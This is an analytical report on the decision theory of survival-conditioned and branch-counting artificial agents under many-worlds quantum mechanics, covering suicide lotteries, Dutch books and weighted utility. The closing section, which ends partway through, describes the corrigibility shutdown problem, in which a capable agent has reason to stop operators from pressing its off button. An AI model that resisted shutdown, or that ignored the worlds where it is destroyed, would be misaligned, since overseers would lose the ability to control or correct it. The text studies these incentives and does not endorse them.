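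A final date can also affect what the agent does long before that date. In another of their examples, an agent can stop and take 1. If it continues, it has equal chances of being destroyed, staying where it is, or reaching a better state. If the better state is worth 1.2 and each step of delay reduces payoffs by 10 percent, an agent that expects to stop at the next step values continuing at 0.9 × (1 + 1.2) / 2 = 0.99, so it stops now. If there is a final step at which it has to stop, the same reasoning applies at every earlier step, so it stops at the start. Without a final step, it may either stop at the start or continue until it reaches the better state or is destroyed. Half of the runs that continue end in destruction, but the survivors average about 1.03, which is better than stopping. The agent's utilities alone do not determine which plan it will follow.

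A designer could also average rewards separately at each date, over the agents still alive at that date. Carmona and colleagues compare this to animals that forage independently and share the food equally among those still alive at the end of each period. An agent destroyed in its second year still contributes to the first year's average. If the average included only agents that survived to the end, that agent's first-year reward would be left out.

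Injuries matter more the further the agent looks ahead. The philosopher David Lewis drew the "terrifying corollary" from the quantum argument that an observer should expect to live for ever in an increasingly damaged state. *Should we fear quantum torment?* (Aranyosi 2012) recounts this corollary but argues from empirical facts for a much more reassuring conclusion.

Which risks an artificial agent would take depends partly on whether injury makes its later destruction more likely. Suppose it has a 1 percent chance of permanent injury each year. If injured agents last as long as intact ones, about 63 percent of survivors are injured after a century, and eventually nearly all of them are. But if an injured agent has an 11 percent chance of destruction each year and an intact one has none, the injured share of survivors settles at about 9 percent. An agent with a very long horizon would therefore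 prefer that injury make it more likely to be destroyed.

### What outsiders see

Suppose the agent takes ten gambles in a row, each of which adds 1 to its utility and has a 50 percent chance of destroying it. The branches where it survives all ten have a total weight of 1/1,024, or about 0.1 percent. The agent values the series at 10 because it ignores all the other branches. A measure-weighted agent that assigned destruction a utility of 0 would value it at about 0.01. The operators have a 75 percent chance of finding the agent destroyed within two gambles and a 99.9 percent chance within ten.

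If a company ran 1,024 copies of the agent and each took its own ten gambles, about one copy would remain, with a record of ten wins and no losses. Anyone who judged the design only by the copies still running would think it had never failed. *Conditional McKean-Vlasov control* (2025) connects this kind of decision problem with Fleming–Viot processes, in which a copy of a surviving particle replaces each particle that is lost. The population therefore stays the same size, much as the agent's rescaled weights always add up to 1.

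Achdou and colleagues describe their version of the problem as an attempt to model limited rationality. Their example is a political leader who disregards how decisions affect the climate and keeps thinking the situation is safe while disaster becomes more likely. A survival-conditioned agent, by contrast, may know the odds of disaster and ignore them.

Their model has an optional term that makes the agent give some weight to its chance of survival. The term adds ε ln S to a plan's utility, where S is the chance of survival and ε sets the strength of the penalty. With ε = 1, the project with a 95 percent chance of destruction is worth 12 − 3 = 9, so the agent takes the safe option, which is worth 10. It would still take the ten gambles, because each one adds 1 and the penalty subtracts only 0.69.

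## How would a branch-counting agent act?

A branch-counting agent gives every branch the same importance, whatever its weight, so it can make odd choices even when nothing threatens to destroy it. If a measurement has two outcomes, and therefore two branches, the agent treats it as an even bet, however unlikely one outcome is. The standard lottery is decided by such a measurement, so the agent values it at 54.5, and would still do so if the chance of winning fell from 1 percent to one in a million.

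The agent's choice therefore depends on exactly what the device measures. Suppose another device has 100 possible results of equal weight, and the agent wins only on result 7. The agent wins in one of 100 branches, so the average is (100 + 99 × 9) / 100 = 9.91, and it declines. If the device measured only whether the result was 7, there would be two branches and the agent would play, even though the chance of winning would still be 1 percent.

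A branch-counting agent gives too much weight to rare disasters as well as rare prizes. One project in the previous section had a 99 percent chance of utility 12 and a 1 percent chance of damage with utility −300. If a quantum measurement with two outcomes decided the result, the branch-counting agent would value the project at (12 − 300) / 2 = −144, while the measure-weighted agent would value it at 8.88. The branch-counting agent would therefore overpay for both lottery tickets and insurance.

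As the weight of the winning branch shrinks, the value of the standard lottery stays at 54.5, then drops to 9 when the weight is exactly zero. The philosopher Simon Saunders, in *Branch-counting in the Everett Interpretation of quantum mechanics*, argues that real experiments never reach a weight of exactly zero. In his example, the weight depends on the angle between the device that prepares a particle and the device that measures it, and nobody can align the two perfectly. A swindler could therefore align a lottery machine so well that players practically never won, and the agent would still treat it as an even bet. Saunders considers the sudden drop at zero a decisive objection to branch counting.

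### Splitting after a win

The agent can raise its average further by arranging more measurements in the branch where it wins. Each two-way measurement doubles the number of winning branches, all still with utility 100, while there is still only one losing branch.

| Further measurements after a win | Winning branches | Losing branches | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 54.5 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 69.7 |
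| 3 | 8 | 1 | 89.9 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 1 | 99.9 |

The winning branches still have a total weight of 1 percent, however many there are. The operators have a 99 percent chance of finding an agent that lost the lottery and never used the equipment it had prepared for a win.

If each measurement used up 1 unit of utility, the agent would plan six of them, for an average of about 92.7. It would also try to stop the losing branch from splitting. Ten measurements after a loss and none after a win would lower the average to about 9.1, and the agent would do better to decline. Measurements made whether the agent wins or loses double the number of branches on both sides, so the average doesn't change.

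The agent has to arrange this in advance. Once it has seen that it won, all its future branches have utility 100, so the average is 100 whether or not it measures anything. If measuring would reduce its utility even slightly, it will refuse. Like the survival-conditioned agent that has just lost a lottery, it needs a precommitment to carry out its plan.

### Copying instead of splitting

A computer program can multiply itself without any quantum measurement. In *The Anthropic Trilemma*, Yudkowsky (2009) imagines a program that buys a ticket in a quantum lottery with odds of a billion to one and has itself suspended before the draw. If it wins, its computer makes a trillion copies, runs them for ten seconds so that they all experience winning, then merges them into one program and restarts it. If it loses, it wakes up without being copied.

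Suppose the program uses the branches' weights but counts each copy within a branch separately. For those ten seconds, the winning branch counts for a trillion times one billionth, or 1,000, against about 1 for the losing branch. So the program should expect to wake up and find that it has won. After the copies merge, the winning branch contains one program again and counts for one billionth.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested to Yudkowsky that the program should expect to have won after five seconds and to have lost after fifteen. But the result doesn't change between those times, so the two probabilities ought to be the same. Yudkowsky was reluctant to accept Bostrom's answer and offered no solution of his own.

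Yudkowsky also noticed that quantum branching avoids the problem. When a branch splits into a trillion parts, their weights add up to the original's, and merging them again would not change the total. An agent that weights branches by measure therefore gains nothing by splitting after a win. He could not see what equivalent rule would apply to programs, since the number of processors running a program can go up or down. An artificial agent that counted its own copies could try a version of this trick even if it handled quantum branches correctly.

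Whether the trick appeals to the agent depends on whether it averages over its copies or adds them up. *Revisiting the anthropic trilemma I* turns the case into bets for chocolate bars, with a one-in-a-million lottery. An agent that averages over the copies in each branch would not give up one bar now so that one of the trillion winning copies gets two, because it values that offer at 2 bars divided by a million trillion. It would value two bars for every winning copy at only two millionths of a bar. An agent that adds up the copies would value this second offer at 2 million bars.

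### Adding branches up

An agent that adds up value across branches instead of averaging it has a reason to keep measuring in any branch where its life is worth living. One more two-way measurement doubles its total, from 100 to 200 if it has won the standard lottery and from 9 to 18 if it has lost. The agent needs no precommitment, because splitting looks as attractive to it after it has seen the result as before.

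The agent would sacrifice a lot for more branches. Suppose it starts with utility 10, and each measurement doubles the number of branches but lowers utility by 1 in every resulting branch. After eight measurements it has 256 branches with utility 2 each, a total of 512. A ninth would leave 512 branches with utility 1 each, the same total. In every branch, the operators would see an agent that had given up most of its utility for measurements with no other use.

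It would also put off rewards. Given a choice between 10 now and 6 after the next two-way split, it would wait, because two successors would then receive 6 each. If another split were always about to happen, and each wait reduced the reward by less than half, it would never collect the reward.

The agent's behavior also depends on where its designers set zero on the utility scale. Subtracting 20 from every utility makes no difference to an agent that averages utilities across branches, but it can change the choices of an agent that adds them. Declining the lottery would then be worth −10, and a second branch would make the total −20. The agent would avoid measurements as persistently as it had sought them, even though it would prefer each outcome to the others by the same amount as before.

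### A sure loss

Someone else can also make the averaging agent lose money in every branch. Suppose a bet pays 1 if the agent wins the lottery and nothing if it loses, and the agent values each unit of money equally.

1. Before the draw, the agent expects two branches, one of them a win. It values the bet at 0.50 and buys it for 0.50.
2. The draw takes place, but the agent does not look at the result. In the losing branch only, a machine makes another measurement, with 99 possible outcomes. There are now 100 branches, and only one of them is a win.
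3. The agent still doesn't know which branch it is in. It now values the bet at 0.01 and sells it for 0.01.

The agent has lost 0.49 in every branch, including the one where it won, and the bookmaker did not need to know the result. The trade also works in reverse. If the agent sells the bet for 0.50 and the winning branch then splits into 99, it will pay 0.99 to buy the bet back, again losing 0.49. The measure-weighted agent would value the bet at 0.01 throughout, because splitting a branch does not change its total weight.

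A Dutch book is a set of trades that guarantees a loss. Khawaja, in *Conquering Mount Everett*, credits the argument that branch counters are open to one to Sean Carroll and Charles Sebens, and also to Daniel Peterson. The agent sells the bet after the branches have split but before it has seen the outcome. Carroll (2014) describes the same interval in *Why Probability in Quantum Mechanics is Given by the Wave Function Squared*. He and Sebens argue that giving each branch an equal probability at that point would be a mistake, though a tempting one.

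Wallace attributes the problem to inconsistency over time. If the agent thinks it has an even chance of winning the draw, then by the rules of probability its later probability of having won should be 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5, because the extra measurement doesn't change whether it won. Counting branches gives 0.01 instead, although the agent has learned nothing about the draw and knew about the second machine all along.

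The plan to split after a win has the same defect. Khawaja reports that one of Wallace's axioms requires an agent to be indifferent to splitting when all its successors get the same reward. The averaging agent satisfies this axiom once it has won, because any number of branches with utility 100 average 100, but violates it before the draw, because the same splitting raises its average from 54.5 to 99.9.

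Some critics do not think that a rational agent must follow Wallace's axioms. *Decision Theory is a Red Herring for the Many Worlds Interpretation* (2008) objects that he proves only that his assumptions imply the Born rule. *Analysis of Wallace's Proof of the Born Rule in Everettian Quantum Mechanics* (Mandolesi, 2018) also denies that the proof shows following the rule is rational. But the sure loss would remain a problem even if the critics were right, because it requires only two prices and an agent willing to trade at both.

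### Counting only the final branches

An agent that knows the losing branch will split into 99 could refuse to buy the bet for 0.50. It can count the 100 branches that will exist afterwards and value the bet at 0.01 from the start. This defeats the bookmaker, but it requires the agent to know which branches are final.

Branches keep splitting, so the agent has to choose when to count them. Suppose the losing branch splits into 99 tonight and the winning branch splits into 9,900 tomorrow. The bet is worth 0.50 if the agent counts immediately after the draw, 0.01 if it counts tonight, and 0.99 if it counts tomorrow. None of these times is obviously the right one.

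The agent also has to predict every later measurement that happens more often after one result than after the other. A bookmaker who hid the second machine until after the sale could still take 0.49 from the agent. Hiding the machine would not work against a measure-weighted agent, because nothing the bookmaker does after the draw can change the weight of winning.

Even with perfect foresight, an agent that counts final branches would not behave normally. Foresight protects it from splitting caused by other people, but it can still cause splitting itself to increase the number of final branches in which it wins. That is why it plans ten measurements after a win.

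Khawaja proposes counting branches at a less arbitrary time, when the agent observes the result. In one of his cases, as in Wallace's reward example, only one result of a measurement leads to a second measurement. An observer who looks right after the first measurement should give that result a probability of 1/2, because later splitting makes no difference to someone who has already looked. An observer who keeps their eyes closed until after the second measurement should give it 2/3.

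This rule avoids the sure loss if the agent knows in advance when it will look. If it knew it would keep its eyes closed until the losing branch had split, it would pay only 0.01 for the bet. But the agent can improve its prospects by waiting to look. In the standard lottery, an agent that looked at once would expect to see a win with probability 1/2. If ten measurements were made after a win, and the agent waited until they were done before looking, it would expect to see a win with probability 1,024/1,025.

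The rule can also be repaired by dividing importance equally at each split, as in *The Everett Interpretation*. The winning branch then keeps its half share however often either side splits, so neither the bookmaker nor the agent can change the odds later. But the agent still treats a long shot with two outcomes as an even bet, and it now cares about the order of events. In an example from *Quantum immortality*, ten copies made at the same time each have a 1 in 10 chance of being the original person's continuation. If each copy is made from the one before, the last has a chance of only 1 in 1,024. If a machine tested lottery numbers one at a time, with a two-way measurement for each, the agent would want its own number tested first, because its winning branch would then have a share of 1/2, compared with 1/1,024 if its number were tested tenth.

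### Whether there is a number to count

So far the agent's model of the world has supplied the number of branches. Greaves (2003), in *Understanding Deutsch's Probability in a Deterministic Multiverse*, objects that the actual number of branches is not well defined, and recommends that an agent care about its future branches in proportion to their weights. In a passage that Khawaja quotes, Wallace explains why no finest division exists. If the branches are divided more and more finely, the pieces eventually interfere with each other and no longer count as separate branches. This happens gradually, so there is no exact point at which to stop dividing and count.

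Real equipment makes counting harder still. According to Saunders, a single run of any realistic experiment produces huge numbers of branches for each outcome, because particles in the apparatus constantly collide with each other and with their surroundings. Even the faint radiation left over from the early universe is enough to cause branching in objects as small as a speck of dust. The ratio of winning to losing branches depends on how the apparatus responds to each result, and is likely to vary from one run to the next. An agent counting these branches might care whether a win lit a lamp or rang a bell, because the two could produce different numbers of collisions.

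Khawaja accepts that the number of branches is vague but denies that this defeats the rule. The probabilities in statistical mechanics, the theory that explains heat through the motion of particles, may be vague too, yet physicists still rely on them. He suggests that an agent could use a range of probabilities, one for each acceptable way of counting. It could also follow only the advice that every acceptable count supports.

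The agent would sometimes gamble despite this vagueness. In the standard lottery, plain play is better than declining whenever the winning share of branches is above 1/91, or about 1.1 percent. If the acceptable counts put that share between 20 and 90 percent, the lottery is worth between 27.2 and 90.9, and the agent plays whichever count it uses. If the share could be anywhere from almost 0 to almost 100 percent, the agent could not use counting to decide whether to play.

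Khawaja also has a positive argument for counting, based on the accuracy of an agent's predictions. Suppose that the agent gives winning a probability δ, and that m of its n successors win. Each winner's error is (1 − δ)² and each loser's is δ². The total error,

m(1 − δ)² + (n − m)δ²,

is smallest when δ = m/n, which is the share of branches that win. With one winner and one loser, a prediction of 0.5 gives a total error of 0.5, while a prediction of 0.01 gives about 0.98.

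The argument works only if errors in all branches matter equally. If the losing branch has a weight of 0.99 and the agent weights errors by branch, the total becomes 0.01(1 − δ)² + 0.99δ², which is smallest at δ = 0.01. Khawaja recognizes that equal weighting is the disputed step and defends it separately. He argues that pain hurts just as much in a low-weight branch, so it is strange to require an agent to accept agony for millions of low-weight successors in return for a benefit to a few high-weight ones. This is a serious challenge to the view that rational agents must care about successors in proportion to their weight. But it supports equal concern for successors, and an agent with equal concern could still be unable to say how many successors it has.

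His other argument starts from exchangeability, the principle that probabilities should not depend on the order of events when the frequencies are the same. He applies it to all the ways of assigning observers to branches. The same number of observers see each result in every assignment, so all assignments should be equally probable, and an observer then has the same chance of being in any branch. The philosopher Dizadji-Bahmani also defends counting in *In Defence of Branch Counting in an Everettian Multiverse*.

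### Counts that agree with the weights

Saunders thinks the old rule counts the wrong things. He groups branches into pieces of equal amplitude, and therefore equal weight, and counts the pieces. With a unit of 0.0001, the winning side of the standard lottery contains 100 pieces and the losing side 9,900, so the average is 9.91. A different unit changes both numbers but leaves their ratio the same, apart from tiny rounding errors.

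An agent that counted this way would gain nothing by splitting after a win. Ten measurements produce 1,024 winning branches, each with a weight of 0.01/1,024. If the agent counts in units of that weight, it has to divide the losing side into 101,376 pieces of the same size, so the winning share is still 1 percent. The bookmaker also gains nothing by dividing the losing branch into 99 parts, since that doesn't increase the branch's total weight.

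The new count does not help an agent that adds up branches. Only the ratios between counts are independent of convention, so the total depends on the unit chosen. If the agent keeps the same unit, the total stays the same however many measurements it makes.

Saunders says that choosing equal weights, which might look like rigging the count to get the Born rule, has a long history in physics. In the 1870s, Ludwig Boltzmann counted the possible states of a gas by dividing them into cells of equal volume, and Saunders argues that Planck, Bose, Einstein and Dirac later used the same procedure in quantum theory.

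Khawaja objects that Saunders groups branches by amplitude without consistently checking for interference, whereas physicists identify branches by the absence of interference between them. He also doubts that sudden jumps are a fault in a counting rule, because other accepted quantities in quantum mechanics jump too. If he is right, Saunders's pieces may not be the branches that decoherence produces. An agent could still count them, and it would make the same choices as a measure-weighted agent.

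In *Drift-Diffusion in Mangled Worlds Quantum Mechanics*, Hanson (2003) still counts branches equally but changes which ones he counts. Decoherence is never perfect, so large worlds slightly affect small ones. In his model, larger worlds suddenly and permanently "mangle" any world that becomes small enough. Most observers in the remaining worlds would remember results that nearly match the Born rule.

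If Hanson's model is right, splitting after a win makes the winning worlds smaller and so brings them closer to being mangled. An agent that counted only intact worlds would therefore behave almost normally. Because the model only approximates the Born rule, a small error could still reverse a close decision. In the standard lottery, the agent would play if the winning share rose from 1 percent to just over 1.1 percent.

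An agent can therefore count branches without gambling on every long shot or losing money to the bookmaker, if its count reproduces the weights. The strange behavior comes from naive counts, which ignore the weights.

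## Is such an agent making a mistake, or does it only want something unusual?

A branch counter that buys and sells the same bet at two prices is certain to lose money, which is a mistake by almost any standard. An agent that ignores worlds where it is destroyed is harder to fault, because its predictions can all be correct. Philosophers have argued for more than twenty years about whether a believer in many worlds should ignore the branches in which they die. Most of their arguments also apply to an artificial agent, but some depend on facts about experience or branching that the agent's formula doesn't use.

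### The case for counting only survivors

Tegmark distinguishes an outside view of the world, in which a single quantum state evolves predictably, from the inside view of an observer who sees one result after another. To find the probability that an observer will see a given result, he converts weights into probabilities at the moment she becomes aware of the result. If a result destroys her before she can notice it, that branch contains no such moment, and he held that the method no longer applies. He later changed his mind, arguing in his 2014 book *Our Mathematical Universe* that the observer should expect only the normal chance of survival, because her surviving branch has less weight than the branch she started from.

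In a lecture published in 2004, after his death, David Lewis asked what a believer in many worlds should expect. He argued that nobody should expect, even slightly, to experience being dead, "because there is no such experience" (quoted in *Expecting Immortality*, 2007). If expectations concern only experiences, the believer has to divide them among the branches where he or she still has experiences. Lewis did not believe in many worlds and was not recommending that anyone act on this.

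Mark William O'Brien gives a more careful defense in *The Costs of Rejecting Quantum Immortality*, a 2025 preprint. He thinks "What should I expect?" can mean either "What will happen?" or "What will my successors experience, given that I have some?" The weights give the answer to the first question. For the second, he compares the agent to a person wondering what home they could offer a child. That person considers only the futures in which they have a child, and leaves out the others as irrelevant rather than counting them as zero. O'Brien thinks believers in quantum immortality leave out the futures without successors in the same way, so their view doesn't conflict with the Born rule.

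The comparison shows that the conditional question makes sense, but answering it isn't enough to choose an action. Someone deciding whether to have a child has to compare the futures with a child to the futures without one. The survival-conditioned agent likewise chooses between actions that determine how often it survives, but it judges them by a number that doesn't measure this.

O'Brien also restricts the argument to utility that comes from an agent's own experience. Like the agent in the doomsday lottery that ignored only its own fate, his believer still gives full weight to other people's grief. The survival-conditioned agent ignores everything in the worlds it does not survive, so even a successful defense of his believer would not apply to it.

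The usual objection is that an agent's weight shrinks with every gamble. Turchin replies that whether this matters depends on what the agent values. He imagines a mother who needs $1,000 to pay for her child's treatment and has a 1 in 10 chance of winning it. If losing killed her, the child would have neither treatment nor mother in nine-tenths of the worlds, so she has good reason to care about weight. Someone who cares only about what they will feel could ignore those worlds. Turchin calls the mother's values "world-caring" and thinks that evolution favors them. Even so, in *Quantum immortality*, he and James Miller both accept "high chances" that quantum immortality is real.

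Turchin's second kind of value also includes caring only that at least one world has some property. An agent with this value has no use for a self-destruction device, because if it only wants some world in which it has won 100, playing the standard lottery without the device also gives it that world.

He also replies that the weight lost in a gamble might come back. In a large enough universe, a mind that forgets something becomes identical to other minds that differed from it only in that memory. Forgetting one bit would double the number of copies, so forgetting a thousand bits would make up for a thousand gambles at even odds. Turchin finds it absurd for a person to seek this, but suggests that an AI that multiplied utility by measure might erase its own memory to gain measure. He is also unsure whether quantum branches merge in this way. The measure-weighted agent in this report would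 have no such motive, because the weights of an action's outcomes add up to 1 whatever the agent forgets, and forgetting creates no new world in which it has won.

### Why the other branches might count

The philosopher Peter J. Lewis argued that the many-minds theory, a relative of many worlds in which an observer's mind divides, tells people to accept an even chance of death to avoid a lesser penalty. In *Why you don't want to get in the box with Schrödinger's cat* (2003), the philosopher Papineau replied that this follows only if an agent should judge an action by its results for the agent's successors. If the agent should judge by all the outcomes, whether or not a successor is there to experience them, the theory gives the same advice as common sense.

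He considers preferring the first premise on the grounds that only experiences have value, so a future without them counts for nothing. But he can care whether his garden flourishes after his death, even if nobody will ever enjoy it. The same grounds would also justify too much, because a person in a single world could use them to ignore the risk of death.

Peter Lewis argued that the probabilities of the outcomes the agent survives have to be rescaled until they add up to one. Papineau calls this "premature renormalization". A survivor should be certain of having survived, but the agent decides earlier, when its chance of survival is still 50 percent. O'Brien objects that a branching universe has only weights, not objective chances, and that the dispute is about how to turn those weights into expectations. This objection has some force if the universe branches, but it doesn't defend a survival-conditioned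 agent that faces an ordinary disk failure in a world with one future.

Papineau accepts the agent's reasoning in one case, where branches exist only if minds experience them. There would then be no branch without a survivor, so the agent would leave nothing out. He points out that, on such a theory, an action that would probably destroy all sentient life would pose no danger. Few versions of the many-worlds interpretation make branches depend on minds.

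The fact that every survivor will be glad to have played is not a reason to play. *Quantum immortality sounds exactly like the mythical hell* gives the example of a pill that makes people ill and also makes them believe that taking it was a good idea. Everyone who takes the pill approves of it afterwards, but that doesn't make it worth taking. The present agent makes the decision, and it can object to being destroyed whatever its survivors would think.

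O'Brien reports two arguments from Carroll's book *Something Deeply Hidden* (2019). The first is that many people find the prospect of sudden oblivion upsetting in itself, and the branches that contain it are as real as the others. The second is that successors are separate people once they have split, so a million dollars for one does not compensate another who has lost a dollar. The second argument explains why the successors who lose matter, but it is hard to reconcile with expected utility, which lets gains in some branches outweigh losses in others. Taken strictly, it would count against an excellent bet as well as a fatal one.

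According to O'Brien, Wallace argues that if the impossibility of experiencing oblivion were a good reason to expect survival, it would be a good reason in a single world too. O'Brien answers that only a branching world guarantees a successor. In a single world, the agent's experience may end. This is a fair defense of belief in quantum immortality, but it doesn't defend the survival-conditioned agent in most of the situations it would meet, because the agent's formula works the same way with or without branches.

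The defense also works only if destruction is very fast. *Expecting Immortality* considers a person who splits in two, one of whom dies soon afterwards, and suggests that the person should partly expect to live that short life with nothing after it. O'Brien therefore considers only ideal cases, in which any death happens at the moment of branching. A real machine takes time to read a measurement and act on it, and during that time there is a doomed successor that could ask which branch it is in.

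All these replies assume that weight can serve as probability. Papineau (2004), in *David Lewis and Schrödinger's Cat*, argues that many worlds accounts for probability better than orthodox views do. Adlam and Barandes (2026), in *Against Many Worlds*, argue that, for structural reasons, no approach can derive the Born rule from many worlds. If they are right, Papineau can't explain why weight matters. The problem is worse for believers in quantum immortality, because Adlam and Barandes also hold that an interpretation must account for the Born rule to be viable. Many worlds would then not be viable, and without branches nothing guarantees a survivor.

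### What the reply costs

O'Brien accepts that the reply is tenable but thinks it has a drawback. He is arguing against "austere" believers in many worlds, who want to posit the quantum state and as little else as possible, and he counts Carroll and Wallace among them.

One drawback concerns evidence. Suppose an agent has survived against enormous odds. Papineau denies that this supports many worlds, because the agent has learned that *it* survived, which is no more likely with many worlds than with one. O'Brien compares this to Roger White's argument about the physical constants, which seem finely tuned for life. White argues that other universes cannot explain why *this* universe is hospitable. O'Brien thinks that if Papineau's argument works, White's does too, and believers in many worlds have to stop using a multiverse to explain fine-tuning. Carroll, Papineau and Wallace have all been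 open to that explanation.

Papineau's argument also depends on there being a fact about which successor is the original agent. There is such a fact under David Lewis's theory of identity, in which two people with a shared past existed all along. O'Brien argues that without such a fact, "I survived", said after the event, means only that the survivor survived. Carroll explicitly rejects any hidden essence of a person.

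O'Brien thinks that showing it is objectively wrong to ignore one's own destruction requires either Lewis's theory of identity or an objective truth about which utility functions are rational. Wallace's derivation of the Born rule can't settle the matter, because it begins with a set of possible rewards, and the dispute is about whether oblivion belongs in that set. Wallace admits that he has no conclusive argument.

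A critic can avoid this second problem by making a weaker claim. Papineau can say that he cares about the branches in which he dies, in proportion to their weight, without claiming that every rational being must. A critic can also accuse the agent of inconsistency without saying which desires are correct, because that charge depends only on the agent's own preferences.

O'Brien thinks that if physics leaves the question open, psychology might decide it. He imagines a society that discovers its reactors have been creating bubbles of vacuum decay for twenty years. Each bubble would expand at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached. The inhabitants conclude that they have survived only in rare branches, and after some years of alarm most of them stop worrying and come to believe in quantum immortality. O'Brien argues that this makes it the more livable view. But survivors would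 grow calm whether or not their view was sensible, because none of them remembers a disaster. He replies that their calm reveals what they value. But their calm is evidence only of what survivors value, and the dispute is about whether the people in the destroyed branches count too.

### The same wins, with the losers alive

An argument from online discussion avoids most of this philosophy by comparing the standard lottery with and without the self-destruction device. The agent wins 100 either way in branches with a total weight of 1 percent. In the other 99 percent, it keeps 9 without the device and is destroyed with it. If having 9 is better than being destroyed, then playing without the device is at least as good in every branch and better in those where the agent loses, which decision theorists call dominance.

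This argument works well against people, who almost always prefer living with a loss to dying. The survival-conditioned agent can avoid it, because its formula never compares 9 with destruction. If the agent has already lost, the formula gives certain destruction a value of 0/0, which is undefined. Its designers could fill this gap by making it prefer surviving with 9 to being destroyed, but it would then violate dominance whenever it chose the device. Without some such addition, it contradicts none of its preferences.

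Wallace makes a related argument in *The Emergent Multiverse*. He says that an agent that prefers certain life to certain death must also prefer to live in the high-weight branches and die in the low-weight ones, rather than the reverse. A survival-conditioned agent that gets 10 whenever it survives is indifferent between a 99 percent chance of survival and a 1 percent chance. It escapes Wallace's conclusion only because it doesn't rank certain death against certain life.

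### Breaking the independence axiom

Another objection uses only values that the formula supplies. Under the independence axiom, an agent that prefers lottery L to lottery M should still prefer L if there is some chance that it will get a third lottery, N, instead, whichever of the two it chooses. An agent that satisfies this axiom and some more technical ones is an expected-utility maximizer.

Suppose a risky plan has a 10 percent chance of yielding 60 and otherwise destroys the agent, while a safe plan yields 50 for certain. The survival-conditioned agent values the risky plan at 6 / 0.1 = 60, so it prefers that plan. Now suppose the plan goes ahead only if a fair coin lands heads, and on tails the agent survives with 0.

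| Plan | On its own | Only on heads, with 0 on tails |
|---|---|---|
| Risky | 60 | 3 / 0.55 ≈ 5.5 |
| Safe | 50 | 25 / 1 = 25 |

The coin reverses the agent's preference, although tails brings the same result with either plan. Tails makes up half of the outcomes the agent survives with the safe plan, but ten-elevenths with the risky plan, because the agent then rarely survives heads. The zero from tails therefore lowers the risky plan's average much more.

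A trader could profit from the reversal. Suppose the agent holds a ticket for the risky plan on heads, and each unit of money is worth one unit of utility. Before the toss, the agent pays 1 to exchange the ticket for the safe plan, because it values the safe plan at 24 and the risky plan at 5.5. If the coin lands heads, it pays another 1 to change back, because it now values the risky plan at 58 and the safe plan at 49. It then has its original plan and is 2 poorer. If the coin lands tails, the agent is 1 poorer. In every outcome it survives, it would have done better to refuse both trades. An agent that foresaw the second trade would refuse the first, or would pay up to about 19.5 for a commitment to keep the safe plan.

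People sometimes confuse this principle with another, that adding an option should not change how an agent ranks the others. The rule does satisfy that one, because a plan's survivor average does not depend on which other plans are available.

Breaking the independence axiom does not make the rule formless. It is close to the weighted utility theory of the economist Chew Soo Hong, who published an influential version in 1983. Chew gives each outcome a utility and also an importance, here written φᵢ, so that a lottery is worth

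V = (Σ wᵢφᵢuᵢ) / (Σ wᵢφᵢ), over all outcomes.

If every outcome has the same importance, this is expected utility. If survived outcomes have an importance of 1 and destruction has an importance of 0, it is the survival-conditioned rule. Chew wanted to accommodate the Allais paradox, a pair of choices between lotteries in which many people break the independence axiom. His agents still obey a weaker condition called betweenness, which says that a random mixture of two lotteries is never better than the better one or worse than the worse one. The survival-conditioned agent also obeys it, as long as it has some chance of surviving each lottery. A half-and-half mixture of the risky and safe plans is worth 28 / 0.55, about 50.9, which lies between 50 and 60.

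Chew's standard theory requires every importance to be above zero, and even a small positive importance makes a large difference. Suppose destruction has an importance of 0.01 and a utility of 0. The agent then values the destructive version of the standard lottery at about 50, so it still plays. But it declines if the chance of winning falls below about 1 in 900, because destruction is then likely enough to pull the average below 10. With an importance of exactly zero, the agent plays as long as it has some chance of winning, and the value of certain destruction is undefined.

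### Preference or error

Some people who find the destructive lottery crazy still deny that playing it is a mistake. They think a utility function can rank whole worlds in any way, including worlds where the agent no longer exists. An agent that likes being absent from most of its branches has strange tastes, but it may understand physics correctly.

That describes an agent that gives destruction a high fixed utility. Such an agent satisfies the independence axiom, and the trader could not exploit it. But the survival-conditioned agent's choices fit no fixed utility for destruction. Its utilities for the outcomes it survives may be ordinary, but it combines them in an unusual way. Calling this a preference means accepting preferences over whole lotteries that don't come from the value of each outcome.

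Many decision theorists accept such preferences. Weighted utility theory exists because reasonable people seem to have them, and its supporters don't regard every violation of independence as an error. The agent's loss to the trader is harder to defend, because it leaves the agent worse off by its own standard. But the agent loses only because it recalculates after the toss, and it would lose nothing if it could commit to its first plan. The case for calling the agent irrational is strong if it recalculates at every step and weak if it can commit to a plan, though its predictions aren't mistaken in either case.

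### Choosing a policy in advance

In some decision theories, the agent makes all its choices at once. Turchin describes updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed, as a search for the best mapping from observations to actions across all possible histories of the world. The agent evaluates each complete policy by its results in every history, including those it does not survive, and then carries out the best one.

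If destruction has a utility of 0, this agent gives the destructive policy in the standard lottery a value of 1 and declines it. In the coin-toss example, the safe plan is worth 25 and the risky plan 3. After heads they would be worth 50 and 6, so the agent has no reason to change its mind and the trader gets nothing. The agent also avoids Papineau's "premature renormalization", because it never replaces its initial probabilities with those of a survivor.

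Turchin instead says that updateless decision theory rejects the lottery because everyone would eventually lose if everyone played. That may be true, but an updateless agent with no imitators would reject the lottery too. Turchin also reports V. Kosoy's simpler comment that quantum immortality should not affect the choices of anyone who calculates expected utility correctly.

He also suggests that evidential decision theory, which judges an action by what it would indicate about the world, favors the lottery because an agent can only experience surviving. The standard theory conditions on the agent's action and not on its survival, so it includes the outcomes in which the agent is destroyed and gives the destructive option the same value of 1.

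Choosing a policy in advance would not be enough unless the agent also weighted all worlds, including those where it is destroyed. An agent that chose its whole policy by averaging only over worlds where it survives would keep to the safe plan in the coin-toss example, which would defeat the trader. But it would still value the destructive lottery at 100. Because its preferences would be consistent over time, it would follow through after losing without a separate device to force it. That would make it more dangerous to itself than an agent that reconsidered.

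## Why can an agent made indifferent to shutdown gamble in the same way?

Researchers trying to design an agent that wouldn't resist being shut down arrived at the survival-conditioned formula, though few designers would write it into an AI on purpose.

### The shutdown problem

An agent can usually achieve more of its goal while it is running than while it is off, so a capable agent has reason to stop anyone from pressing its off button. Designers could reward it for shutting down, but if the reward is too large, the agent has reason to get the button pressed. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues call this the shutdown problem in *Corrigibility* (2015). They want an agent that shuts down when someone presses the button, does nothing to cause or prevent the press, builds only successors that also obey the button, and otherwise does its job. According to a theorem by the philosopher Elliott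 Thornley, restated in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), an agent that prefers its prospects with the button unpressed will reliably prevent the press, and one with the opposite preference will reliably cause it.

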